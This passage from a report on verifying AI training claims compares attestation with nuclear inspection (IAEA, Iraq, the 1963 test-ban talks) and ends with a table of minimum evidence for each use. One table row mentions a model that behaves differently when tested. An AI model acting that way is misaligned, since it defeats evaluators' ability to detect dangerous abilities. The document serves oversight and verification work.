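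Inspection rights can also weaken if nobody uses them. The IAEA may in theory demand a "special inspection" beyond the usual ones, but Kelley thinks it has forfeited this power by hardly ever using it, with two minor exceptions in the early 1990s. If an attester's contract includes a right to visit unlisted sites or interview any employee, a relying party should ask when the attester last used it.

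The comparison with nuclear material has limits. Enriching uranium can leave traces that inspectors may find in environmental samples long afterwards, while a finished training run leaves little evidence outside the developer's records. However, an attester could start from the chip manufacturers' lists instead of the developer's.

### The price of a closer look

More access could reduce the doubt that attestations leave, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that it can also make agreement between rivals harder. To check a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they connect and what they are doing. This information could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings do military work. The inspected country therefore restricts what inspectors can see. Opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt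 to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

States that resist inspection because they fear exposing secrets are sometimes sincere. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War partly because he worried that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

Better technology may not break this circle. Daley notes that even a short series of compute totals could reveal the pattern of a laboratory's experiments if an analyst combined it with power data, job adverts and satellite images. A country also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from records it hands over today. He would require monitoring systems to separate the compliance result from all other data, and let the inspected side check what they had collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would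 work against a hostile state.

Evidence doesn't settle how much doubt is acceptable, either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley says neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgements about risk. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

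Forty years later, Iraq reversed course and cooperated extensively in the hope of preventing another invasion. According to Kelley, the IAEA then thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. The United States invaded anyway, even though inspectors had come about as close as anyone can to proving a negative.

Daley's circle is an argument from history, since no AI treaty exists to test it on. It seems right for rival states, but it applies much less to a regulator and a company. A developer may fear that an auditor will leak its trade secrets, but it can sue the auditor, and it has no reason to think the regulator is planning to attack it. Companies already let auditors examine their financial records under these conditions.

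His point about timing is harder for attesters to answer. A check gives no warning if it finds a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model. If the 53-day example run began just after a quarterly check, it would finish more than a month before the next one. A late discovery can still help a regulator impose a fine, but a rival state needs to know in time to respond.

### What to accept for each use

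The table below gives a minimum for six common uses. The relying party can accept less only if it has other reasons to think a breach is unlikely, and should ask for more if the developer has misled anyone before.

| Use | Who might deceive, and how | Cost of a mistake | Least acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer comparing coding scores | A seller that reports its best run | A poor purchase, which the customer notices within weeks | An attested list of every run and its settings, plus the customer's own trial |
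| An investor relying on the size of a training run | A developer that exaggerates | Lost money, some of which a court might recover | Reasonable assurance, with confirmation directly from the cloud company |
| A regulator placing a model below 10^25 FLOP | A developer near the threshold that leaves work out | A model escapes stricter duties until someone exposes the error | Reasonable assurance on complete records for that model, a list of exclusions, a margin of error that stays below the threshold, and penalties for false statements |
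| A regulator relying on a claim that testers found no dangerous ability | A developer that limits the tests, or a model that behaves differently when tested | Serious harm before anyone can correct the mistake | Fresh tests by the attester on the released version, with its safeguards off and enough access to try to bring out hidden abilities |
| A government relying on a company's claim that it made no run above a limit | A company that uses chips it has not declared | A dangerous model that nobody is watching | Accounts for all known chips, checks against manufacturers' lists and payments, protected staff interviews, and unannounced visits that can go beyond the declared sites |
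| A state relying on a rival's promise to limit training | A government that can command every source of records | Possibly a permanent loss of security | Inspectors with access to data centres and chip factories, monitoring during training, hardware that both sides trust, and the state's own intelligence; an attestation alone is not enough |
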